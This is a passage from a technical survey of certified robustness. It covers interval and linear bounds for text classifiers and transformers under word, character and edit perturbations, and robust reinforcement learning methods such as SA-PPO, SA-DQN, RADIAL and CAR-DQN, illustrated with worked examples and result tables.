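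$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big)$$

where q₁ and q₂ are the rescaled averages of the best and second-best actions.

For the driving agent mentioned earlier, suppose the averages are 5.0 for braking and 4.2 for accelerating, on a scale from 0 to 10. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is only 0.05. Such small radii are common because Q-values include all future reward, so the difference between two actions is often small compared with the full range.

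Wu and colleagues also certify a lower limit on the total reward over a fixed number of steps. They add noise to every observation and treat all the observations together as one large input. A disturbance of length ε at each of 100 steps has a total length of 10ε, so the guarantee has to cover a much larger change than it would for one decision. They used their methods to evaluate agents trained with several existing algorithms on two Atari games, a highway-driving simulator and CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

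## Bounding a text classifier under word and character changes

Interval bounds start from a region, but the allowed words at each position in a sentence are separate points in embedding space. A box encloses these points by spanning the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate across their embeddings. Together, the boxes for all positions cover every allowed sentence, and bounds propagate from them just as they do from a range of pixel values.

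To build the boxes, the method reads the embedding of each word and each of its substitutes once. A review of 100 words with eight substitutes each has 9¹⁰⁰ possible versions, but the method reads only 900 embeddings. Propagating the boxes then takes the same time however many substitutes each word has.

### A box around two words

Suppose a classifier reads the phrase "good film", and each word has two substitutes:

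| Position | Word | Embedding | First coordinate minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | (3, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | great | (4, 2) | 2 |
| 1 | fine | (2, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | film | (4, 3) | 1 |
| 2 | movie | (5, 4) | 1 |
| 2 | picture | (3, 3) | 0 |

The margin for the label "positive" is the sum of the numbers in the last column. It is 3 for "good film" and 1 for "fine picture", which has the lowest margin of the nine possible phrases. Because the lowest margin is above zero, the classifier labels all nine correctly.

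The box for the first position runs from 2 to 4 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 2 in the second. The box for the second position runs from 3 to 5 and from 3 to 4. The lowest margin in these boxes is (2 − 2) + (3 − 4) = −1, at the points (2, 2) and (3, 4). Neither point corresponds to a word. For example, (2, 2) combines the first coordinate of "fine" with the second coordinate of "great". The bound on the logistic loss is therefore 1.313, while the true adversarial loss is 0.313, and the bound does not certify the phrase.

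A convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains the points, fits more closely. The hull of the three words at the first position is a triangle that excludes (2, 2). The lowest margin over the two hulls is 1. This bound is exact because a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, and every corner is a word. But the hull also contains points that are not words, such as (3.5, 1.5), halfway between "good" and "great". A nonlinear network can fail at such a point even if it handles both words correctly.

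Training can also move the embeddings so that the boxes fit better. If the network replaces each word's first coordinate with the difference between its two coordinates, the margin depends only on that new coordinate. Its lowest values are 1 and 0, so new boxes give the exact minimum of 1. This works only if the network transforms the words before computing the boxes.

### Training against every combination of synonyms

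Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained classifiers on these boxes for two tasks. The first was to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The second, SNLI, was to decide whether one sentence implies a second sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change any number of words in a review, but in SNLI could change words only in the second sentence.

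Each word had up to eight substitutes, its nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings designed to keep words with opposite meanings apart. During testing, but not training, a language model removed substitutes that made the text too improbable. All substitutes were for the original word, so the attacker could not replace a word repeatedly until its meaning drifted.

A simpler defence would be to give interchangeable words the same embedding. Jia and colleagues found that this would destroy too much information, because chains of near-synonyms connect words with opposite meanings. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 would share a single embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

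The models were small. The simplest averaged or summed the word embeddings and passed the result through a few layers. The IMDB models also included a convolutional network (CNN), which processes short windows of text, and an LSTM, which processes one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. The other SNLI model was an early network with attention. As with images, training combined the ordinary loss with the bound and gradually enlarged the boxes. The bound's final weight was 0.8 for IMDB and 0.5 for SNLI. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered the CNN's certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

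Jia and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly altered copies of each training example. In the table, the first number in each cell is accuracy under a genetic attack, which keeps 60 altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them. The second is certified accuracy. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two.

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Training on boxes |
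|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, summed words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

Training on boxes made the models robust and the bounds tight. For the CNN, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by less than one percentage point. Data augmentation did much better on SNLI than on IMDB, probably because random samples cover a larger share of the possible changes to a short sentence than to a review of several hundred words.

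Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for the CNN on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the summed-word model on SNLI. The robust CNN reached only 86% on its own training data, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Each pass through the data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking the same reviews took more than three hours.

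Transforming the embeddings was essential. No CNN had a certified accuracy above 52.2% without the transformation, or with the boxes computed before it. Jia and colleagues also deleted every word outside the vocabulary from the reviews, because these words had no substitutes and a model could have gained certificates by relying on them. This only partly solved the problem, since about half of the words in the vocabulary had no substitutes either.

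### Limiting the number of changes

A box allows every position to change at once, which is too pessimistic if the attacker can make only a few changes, such as three typing errors in a sentence. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) builds a smaller region for this case.

They start with the hull of the original sentence and all sentences that differ from it by one substitution. To allow up to δ substitutions, they stretch the hull by a factor of δ away from the original. The stretched hull contains every sentence with that many changes. Write x for the embeddings of "good film", d₁ for the change from "good" to "fine" and d₂ for the change from "film" to "picture". Then

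$$x+d_1+d_2=\tfrac12(x+2d_1)+\tfrac12(x+2d_2)$$

so "fine picture" lies halfway between two corners of the hull stretched by a factor of 2. In the example above, this region gives a lowest margin of 1, compared with −1 for the boxes. The region is still too large in general, because it lets the most harmful substitution count twice. To get the first intervals, the method passes every corner through the network's first layer and takes the lowest and highest results. The remaining layers use IBP.

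Huang and colleagues tested CNNs with a single convolutional layer on SST, a set of short film-review excerpts, and AG News, a set of news texts in four categories. Word substitutes came from a database of paraphrases and had to be the same part of speech as the original word. A character could change only to one neighbouring key on an American keyboard. These limits let them test every altered sentence, up to 1.4 million for a single example, and measure the exact worst case.

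Each cell shows accuracy on unchanged text, under the HotFlip attack, and in the exact worst case. The attacker could make three changes on SST and two on AG News.

| Data and type of change | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Training on HotFlip attacks | Training on interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, characters | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 |
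| SST, words | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 |
| AG News, characters | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

The network trained on HotFlip attacks seems slightly more robust to typing errors on SST than the one trained on bounds, but its true accuracy is 49 percentage points lower than its accuracy under attack. For example, one model that withstood HotFlip changed its answer when "seen" became "sern". Synonym substitution allows far fewer changes, and there training on bounds gains only 1.9 points over training on attacks and loses 3.3 points of clean accuracy. Bounds are therefore most useful when an attack can search only a small part of the possible changes.

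Embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms closer together also raised the share of sentences that IBP could certify by up to 33.2 percentage points, even for a network with ordinary training.

### Searching inside the hull

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, use the hull for a search instead of a bound. Their method, ASCC, represents a point in the hull as a weighted average of the allowed words' embeddings:

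$$\hat v=\sum_j w_j\,v_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

Here vⱼ is the embedding of the j-th allowed word, and the numbers aⱼ can take any value. The formula ensures that the weights are positive and sum to 1, so the search can follow the gradient without leaving the hull. The method takes ten gradient steps to search for the weights that give the highest loss, then trains the model to reduce the loss at the resulting point.

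The worst point may be a mixture of several words. ASCC therefore penalizes the entropy of the mixture's weights, which is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when all words have equal weight. This penalty raised a CNN's accuracy from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS, an attack that replaces the most important words first. A stronger penalty lowered accuracy under the genetic attack, because the search then failed to find points that were harmful enough.

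The table gives accuracy on IMDB for unchanged reviews, under the genetic attack and under PWWS:

| Training | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 / 1.0 / 0.2 | 87.2 / 7.0 / 11.3 |
| HotFlip adapted to words | 83.2 / 72.5 / 66.7 | 80.3 / 51.2 / 74.1 |
| Boxes and interval bounds | 76.8 / 64.7 / 59.6 | 81.0 / 75.0 / 69.5 |
| ASCC | 82.5 / 79.0 / 77.1 | 81.7 / 78.2 / 76.2 |

ASCC is more accurate than training on boxes in every column, especially for the LSTM, whose long chain of calculations makes intervals loose. But ASCC provides no certificate, so stronger attacks might reduce its accuracy further.

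Because ASCC needs only gradients, it also works with larger models. Dong and colleagues applied it to BERT, a pretrained transformer with about 110 million parameters. Accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%.

### Insertions and deletions

A box for each position works only if every word or character stays in its position. Deleting the first letter of "film" moves the other three, so the box for the first position must now contain "i", the second "l" and the third "m". An insertion moves the letters after it the other way. Deletions and insertions also change the length of the text, whereas IBP assumes an input of fixed length. Replacements alone are also a problem if any character can become any other, because the box at each position then covers the whole alphabet and the region contains every text of that length.

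The Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) limits how much a CNN's margin can change per edit. Its method, LipsLev, relies on the fact that the CNN processes short windows of text and adds up the results. Text that only moves contributes the same amount as before, so only the windows that overlap the edit can change the score.

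The Levenshtein distance compares characters, but the inner layers of a network produce vectors. LipsLev therefore uses a version for sequences of vectors, in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length and replacing it costs the length of the difference. As with images, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, here for this distance, gives a limit G on the change in the margin per edit:

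$$\text{certified number of edits}=\left\lfloor\frac{\text{margin}}{G}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If G is 1 and the margin is 2.3, no two edits can change the answer.

After ordinary training, G is usually far too large. On SST-2, a version of SST, it ranges from 129 to 2,850. LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried adding G to the loss as a penalty. A weak penalty produced accurate networks with almost no certificates, while a strong one produced networks that gave nearly the same answer to every text.

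For each dataset, the next table uses the version of LipsLev with the highest clean accuracy. The exact figures come from trying every possible single edit.

| Dataset | Clean | Exact, one edit | IBP, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 70.0% | 48.8% | 16.1% | 14.6% | 0.7% |
| Fake-News | 100% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 68.7% |
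| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

LipsLev takes about 0.01 seconds per AG News text, compared with about 30 seconds for IBP or for trying every edit. IBP is slow here because it has to run the first layers on every edited text, and there can be 85,686 of them. That slowness also made training with IBP impractical, so the comparison uses networks trained for LipsLev.

The certificates come with a large loss of accuracy. On SST-2, LipsLev reached 63% to 67% validation accuracy, compared with 86% to 89% for similar CNNs with ordinary training. An attacker could also easily make more than two edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) instead uses randomised smoothing, which it adapts to text by making random deletions rather than adding noise.

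### What attention does to intervals

For each word, an attention layer in a transformer computes a score for every other word by multiplying two vectors, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average. Jia and colleagues worked out interval rules for these steps. The product of two intervals lies between the lowest and highest products of their endpoints. A word's weight is highest when its score is at its upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits.

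These rules are correct but ignore that the weights sum to 1. Suppose two words have scores between −1 and 1, and both contribute a value of exactly 1. Their weighted average must be 1. But each weight can lie between 0.119 and 0.881, and interval arithmetic treats the weights separately, so it bounds the average between 0.238 and 1.762. The next layer then multiplies this needlessly wide interval by other uncertain quantities.

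In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly this error grows. They trained transformers with one to three layers to classify Yelp reviews and calculated how far one word's embedding could move without changing the answer. The last column gives the distance to the nearest actual word that changes the answer.

| Layers | Radius certified by intervals | Radius certified by linear bounds | Nearest harmful word |
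|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The second layer reduces the interval radius by a factor of about 1,400 and the third by another 300. Shi and colleagues' linear bounds do much better. They extend the linear relaxations described earlier to attention, which multiplies uncertain quantities by each other. For a product of x and y with lower limits lₓ and l_y, for example, (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, so

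$$xy\ge l_y x+l_x y-l_x l_y$$

Every output of an attention layer depends on every position in the text, so tracing these connections back to the input is slow. Shi and colleagues computed the bounds for attention layers in a forward pass and used the backward calculation elsewhere. On a smaller model, this reduced the time per calculation from about 140 seconds to 26 seconds, and the bounds were almost as tight.

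They did not train these transformers on bounds, so the table does not show how much such training could narrow the intervals. They also left out BERT because they considered it too hard to verify tightly.

### The largest models trained on bounds

The most ambitious published example of such training appears to be *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), which trained a transformer and a one-layer LSTM (hidden size 64) on interval bounds for synonym substitutions. No published work seems to have successfully trained a model as large as BERT this way. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bound propagation gave no usable result for BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. Its own method uses smoothing instead and certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

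More recent work has improved the bounds without clearly changing the scale. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds a penalty to the training loss that limits both the model's sensitivity to a word's embedding and the rate at which that sensitivity changes, called the curvature. In the earlier example with one-number embeddings, the loss was 1 + 0.5e − 0.4e². Its slope at the original word is 0.5 and its curvature is at most 0.8 in size, so moving to a word at 0.5 can raise the loss by at most 0.5 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.35. The true increase is 0.15. Unlike HotFlip's linear estimate, this limit holds for the entire swap. The paper reports up to 23.4% better certified accuracy than earlier methods.

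Researchers also continue to verify transformers, but often only encoders, which are used to classify text, as in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). The evidence for training on bounds therefore comes from small classifiers and does not extend to the language models that generate text.

### What synonym lists leave out

Real attackers are not limited to a list of synonyms. A spammer can rewrite a message, add harmless sentences or misspell a word the filter looks for. Jia and colleagues describe robustness to word substitutions as necessary but not sufficient for understanding language, and Huang and colleagues list paraphrasing among the attacks their guarantee does not cover.

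Dong and colleagues reply that misspellings and added or deleted words usually introduce spelling or grammar errors that automatic checkers can detect, whereas even people may not notice a well-chosen synonym. This is a good reason to start with synonyms, but paraphrases can also be grammatical, so checkers can miss them too. A filter that rejects every misspelt message would also block many legitimate ones.

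An attack can get around a certificate with a small change to the list of allowed substitutes. Jia and colleagues certified their IMDB CNN on 74.2% of reviews, but PWWS reduced the accuracy of this type of model to 69.5% in Dong and colleagues' tests. The certificate did not cover these attacks because PWWS could use substitutes that the language model would have removed.

The lists can also include too much. Jia and colleagues' attack on film reviews, for example, changed "bad" to "wicked" and "worst" to "toughest". A reader might not give the altered review the same label, yet training requires the model to do so. A certificate for text is therefore only as good as its list of substitutes, which is harder to check than a limit on pixel values.

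## Bounding an agent's single decisions

When an attacker alters an agent's observations, the perturbation set can be a simple box, as with images. The networks can also be small. The ones for simulated robots in this section have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so intervals have few layers in which to widen. But nobody has labeled the right action for every observation, so the training losses need another standard, such as the action the agent would choose if its observation were undisturbed. They apply this standard to one time step at a time.

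### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual formal model, the state-adversarial decision process. As in the learned attacks described earlier, the agent acts on an altered observation ŝ, while the reward and the next state depend on the true state s. The attacker must pick ŝ from the perturbation set B(s), usually all observations within ε of s.

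For example, a car with a faulty GPS reading plans its route from the wrong position, but whether it hits a wall depends on its true position. In other models of robustness, the attacker can change the environment itself, such as its friction, or an opponent can make moves that change the true state.

An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to show that such a policy may not exist when an attacker alters the observations. At each step, the agent can stay where it is or move to the next state, going from state 3 back to state 1. It earns one point for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. A point earned t steps later counts for 0.99ᵗ, so earning one point at every step gives a total of 100. The attacker can make any state look like any other.

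| Policy | Start in state 1, no attack | Start in state 1, attacked | Start in state 2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always move on | 34 | 34 | 33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The best ordinary policy earns nothing under attack, because the attacker makes it do the wrong thing in every state. The coin-toss policy ignores its observations, so the attacker cannot affect it, and it does better from state 1 than any deterministic policy. But no policy is best from every state. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must stay whatever it observes, and an agent that always stays earns nothing from state 1.

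### Penalising changes in the agent's action

Because a best policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues limit how much reward an attacker can take away. If V(s) is the expected total reward from state s without an attack and Ṽ(s) is the total under the strongest attack, then

$$\max_s\,[V(s)-\tilde V(s)]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big)$$

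The total variation distance D_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of actions. The constant α depends on the size of the rewards and on the discount factor γ, which reduces the value of rewards at each step.

This inequality gives a reason why penalizing changes in the policy might help, but it is a very weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while the total reward cannot exceed 100. The inequality is therefore informative only if no attack can change the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point.

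Zhang and colleagues added the penalty to several reinforcement learning algorithms. One was PPO, which is common in robot control. Its network typically outputs a mean μ for each control, such as the torque at a joint, and the agent draws its action from a normal distribution around that mean with standard deviation σ. Their version, SA-PPO, adds this penalty for each state:

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\frac12\sum_i\left(\frac{\mu_i(\hat s)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

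Suppose a driving agent's steering angle has mean 0.2 and standard deviation σ = 0.2, and interval bounds show that a disturbance can move the mean anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. The mean can shift by at most 0.3, so the penalty is at most ½ × (0.3/0.2)² = 1.125.

A search can also find the maximum, but it cannot follow the gradient from the true state, because the shift there is zero, its lowest possible value, and so the gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to each step. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found an error in the published code that makes this noise too small early in training, when ε is still small. Several later projects built on the same code and inherited the error.

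A deep Q-network (DQN) instead takes the action with the highest Q-value, a*. In SA-DQN, the penalty is the most by which any rival could overtake a*:

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\}$$

The penalty is the negative of the lowest margin, with the agent's own choice, a*, in place of a label. It stops falling once a* leads every rival by at least a small constant c throughout the perturbation set.

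### How well these penalties worked

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO on the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the Humanoid, three bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The attacker could change each sensor reading by up to ε after normalisation, which puts all readings on a similar scale. Each table cell gives the average reward without an attack, followed by the lowest average under five attacks.

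| Task and ε | Ordinary PPO | Attacks on half of training steps | SA-PPO with search | SA-PPO with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

Agents trained under attack barely learned the tasks. Both forms of SA-PPO were much more robust than ordinary PPO, and on the Humanoid they also got more reward without an attack. The search did better than the bounds on all three tasks, possibly because the bounds are loose. Andam and colleagues found a large gap between the two estimates when training on bounds, although part of the gap could come from a weak search.

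On Atari games, the agents trained on bounds did better. They are the same agents compared earlier with distilled students, under the same attack, which changes each pixel by up to 1/255.

| Game | SA-DQN with search, attacked | SA-DQN with bounds, attacked | Decisions certified with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 23.7 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 1,006 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
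| Road Runner | 20,402 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

None of the decisions of the agents trained with the search could be certified, even in Pong, where the attack did not lower the score. In Freeway, training on bounds reduced the score without an attack to 30.0, compared with 34.0 for an ordinary DQN.

### RADIAL and the cost of a wrong action

SA-DQN's penalty depends on how far a rival could overtake the preferred action, but not on how much harm the wrong action would do. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, take the harm into account in a method called RADIAL. Like the image methods described earlier, it trains on a weighted average of two losses:

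$$L=\kappa\,L_{\text{nominal}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{adversarial}}$$

L_nominal is the learning algorithm's usual loss, computed on undisturbed observations. There are two ways to construct L_adversarial from the network's output limits.

The first is an upper bound on the usual loss under any allowed disturbance. A DQN learns by reducing the squared difference between a Q-value and a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. If the target is 5.5 and the Q-value is 5, the squared difference is 0.25. If a disturbance could move the Q-value anywhere between 3.8 and 5.9, the bound uses 3.8, the limit farther from the target, and the squared difference becomes 2.89.

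The second construction compares actions with one another. Let a be the action the agent took and y a rival, and write Q̲ and Q̄ for the lower and upper limits on a Q-value within the perturbation set. The loss adds up, over all rivals,

$$D_y\cdot\max\Big(0,\;\overline Q(y)-\underline Q(a)+\tfrac12 D_y\Big),\qquad D_y=\max\big(0,\;Q(a)-Q(y)\big)$$

D_y is the Q-difference, the future reward the agent expects to lose by taking y instead. The other factor is the overlap between the two actions' limits. It includes a required gap of half the Q-difference, so the loss reaches zero only when the limits are at least that far apart.

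Suppose the driving agent brakes, an action with a Q-value of 5 and a lower limit of 3.8. It could instead accelerate or brake slightly less hard.

| Rival | Q-value | Upper limit | Q-difference | Required gap | Overlap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3 | 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 4.1 − 3.8 + 1 = 1.3 | 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 |
| Brake less hard | 4.9 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6.0 − 3.8 + 0.05 = 2.25 | 0.1 × 2.25 = 0.225 |

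Braking less hard has the larger overlap, so an attacker could cause this mistake more easily, but the agent would lose only 0.1 points. By accelerating, it would lose 2 points, and this action accounts for over 90% of the adversarial loss. SA-DQN's penalty, computed from the same limits, would be 6.0 − 3.8 = 2.2, all of it from braking less hard. Training would therefore push apart the values of two nearly equivalent actions, with no penalty for accelerating, the dangerous one.

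Forcing apart two almost equally good actions also distorts the Q-values, because the network can satisfy the penalty only by exaggerating the difference between them. The weights in RADIAL's loss largely avoid this, but training has to treat them as constants when computing the gradient. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by reducing the Q-difference to zero, which would leave the agent indifferent between braking and accelerating.

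The overlap loss measures only how well the network separates the actions, so it is not an upper bound on the DQN's training loss. If the limits are far enough apart, the overlap loss is zero even when every Q-value is wrong. For example, if the target for braking were 9, the usual loss would still be (9 − 5)² = 16. A zero overlap loss does prove that no allowed disturbance can make the agent choose an action to which it gave a lower Q-value.

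### The version for PPO

RADIAL's version for PPO uses the first construction. PPO works with the advantage A of each action the agent tried, which measures how much better the action turned out than the agent's average behaviour in that state. It also uses the ratio r between the action's probability under the current policy and its probability when the agent tried it. The loss is

$$-\min\big(rA,\;\mathrm{clip}(r)\,A\big)$$

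where clip(r) keeps the ratio between, say, 0.8 and 1.2, so that one update cannot change the policy too much. Minimising this loss makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely.

RADIAL computes the loss using the lowest probability that any disturbance could produce for an action with a positive advantage, and the highest for an action with a negative advantage. The loss never falls when a good action becomes less likely or a bad one more likely, so the result is an upper bound on the loss under any disturbance.

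Suppose the driving agent tried a steering angle of 0.4. Its mean angle is 0.2 but could move anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. At the start of an update, r is 1.

| How the action turned out | Worst mean | Ratio r | Usual loss | RADIAL's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well, A = +1 | 0.1, farthest from 0.4 | 0.535 | −1 | −0.535 |
| Badly, A = −1 | 0.4, the action itself | 1.649 | 1 | 1.649 |

SA-PPO would add a penalty of 1.125 in both cases, and would do so even if the steering angle did not affect the reward. With an advantage of 0.05, RADIAL's loss for the good action would rise by only about 0.02.

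Andam and colleagues report that Oikarinen and colleagues' released code does not use the loss given in Oikarinen and colleagues' paper. Instead, the code calculates ratios from the lower, upper and undisturbed outputs and takes the worst result. The published scores therefore may not show exactly how well the published formula works.

### RADIAL's claims and later tests

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* tests the method on Atari games, MuJoCo and ProcGen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. It reports that RADIAL agents consistently did better than earlier agents against attacks of varying strength, withstood perturbations up to five times stronger and took 2 to 10 times less computation to train.

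The timings support only part of this last claim. On Atari, training took 17 hours with RADIAL and 35 hours with the earlier method, a speedup at the lower end of the claimed range. On MuJoCo, RADIAL was only 1.5 times as fast as SA-PPO. When Andam and colleagues reimplemented both methods and timed them on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, RADIAL took about 10% longer than SA-PPO, and both took roughly twice as long as ordinary PPO. RADIAL's speed advantage may therefore depend more on the code and training schedule than on the loss.

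The claim about stronger perturbations depends on which ε each agent trained with. Zhang and colleagues' Atari agents trained with ε = 1/255, so a test at 5/255 goes well beyond their perturbation set. An agent trained with a larger ε would have an advantage there, whatever loss it used.

Andam and colleagues also compared the methods under much more thorough attacks, training 2,328 attackers against each agent, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. All agents had the same network and two million training steps. The comparison also included ATLA, which trains agents against learned attackers, and a version of ATLA that uses the PA-AD attack. Each cell gives the average reward without an attack and under the worst attacker.

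| Task and ε | SA-PPO | RADIAL | ATLA | ATLA with PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,054 / 4,028 | 5,401 / 343 | 4,294 / 1,934 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,261 / 869 | 3,106 / 615 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 6,129 / 401 | 3,114 / 543 | 6,132 / 222 | 5,781 / 1,624 |

RADIAL does not consistently beat SA-PPO here. On HalfCheetah, RADIAL lost almost no reward under attack, but SA-PPO was more robust on Hopper. On Walker2d, both failed against the worst attacker, and without an attack RADIAL earned half as much reward as SA-PPO. The two methods based on bounds did much better than explicit adversarial training on HalfCheetah, but the strongest Walker2d agent in the table was trained against PA-AD.

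The reward under the worst attacker can understate how well SA-PPO does on Walker2d. Andam and colleagues' own method, which considers several steps at once, had the highest worst-case reward on all three tasks, but SA-PPO did better than their method on Walker2d when they averaged over more than about the worst 2% of attackers. Results on Walker2d also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2,100 for SA-PPO under one of the attacks. The difference between 401 and 543 is therefore weak evidence about which of the two losses is better.

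These tests cover only PPO on robot control, so they do not check RADIAL's overlap loss or its results on Atari and ProcGen.

### Whether robustness has to cost reward

SA-DQN and RADIAL both add a second aim to the ordinary one, and developers must decide how to weight them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that the two aims usually agree. They assume that a small disturbance never changes which action is truly best, even if it changes which action the agent takes. For example, a ball in Pong is still in the same place when each pixel changes by 1/255. Under this assumption, they prove that the policy that earns the most reward without an attack is also optimal under the strongest attack.

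This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, in which the attacker can make a state look like one that requires a different action. Li and colleagues argue that such states are rare in practice, because with continuous Q-values they lie close to ties, where two actions are equally good. They estimate the share of such states at around εᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions of the state.

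That estimate fits isolated ties, but ties can also form a boundary. Suppose a car should brake when it is less than 30 metres from a wall and keep going otherwise. With a position error of up to one metre, every true distance between 29 and 31 metres is an exception, whatever the car's speed or direction. The share of exceptions is then proportional to ε, which is much larger than εᵈ. The assumption is more plausible for Atari, where few real screens may lie so close to a boundary, than for a robot with noisy sensors.

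Even if the best ordinary policy is already robust, ordinary agents are easy to attack. Li and colleagues argue that this is because training reduces the average error of the Q-values, while an attacker looks for the largest error. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and action a is worth 1 and action b is worth 0 everywhere. A network learns these values correctly except at 100 evenly spaced spikes, each a millionth wide, where it gives b a value of 2. The average error for b is only 0.0002, and the agent chooses wrongly in 0.01% of states. But every state lies within 0.005 of a spike, so an attacker with ε = 0.005 can always make the agent choose b. If the error for both actions were below 0.5 everywhere, the agent would always choose a.

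Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore tries to reduce the largest Bellman error over all nearby states, where the Bellman error is the difference between a Q-value and its training target. It cannot calculate this error exactly because the agent has not visited the altered states, so the rewards and next states that would follow from them are unknown. Instead, it compares the Q-value at the altered observation with the target from the true state. Li and colleagues report that CAR-DQN was among the best methods on several benchmarks, both with and without attacks.

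*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the approach to PPO and shows that the substitute differs from the true error by at most a term measuring how much the target would change between the true and altered states. If the substitute is 0.1 and this term is 2, the true error lies between 1.9 and 2.1, so the training loss can be low while the true error is large. The paper identifies this as a possible source of unstable training. Andam and colleagues' comparison does not include the PPO version.

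### Beyond one decision and one ε

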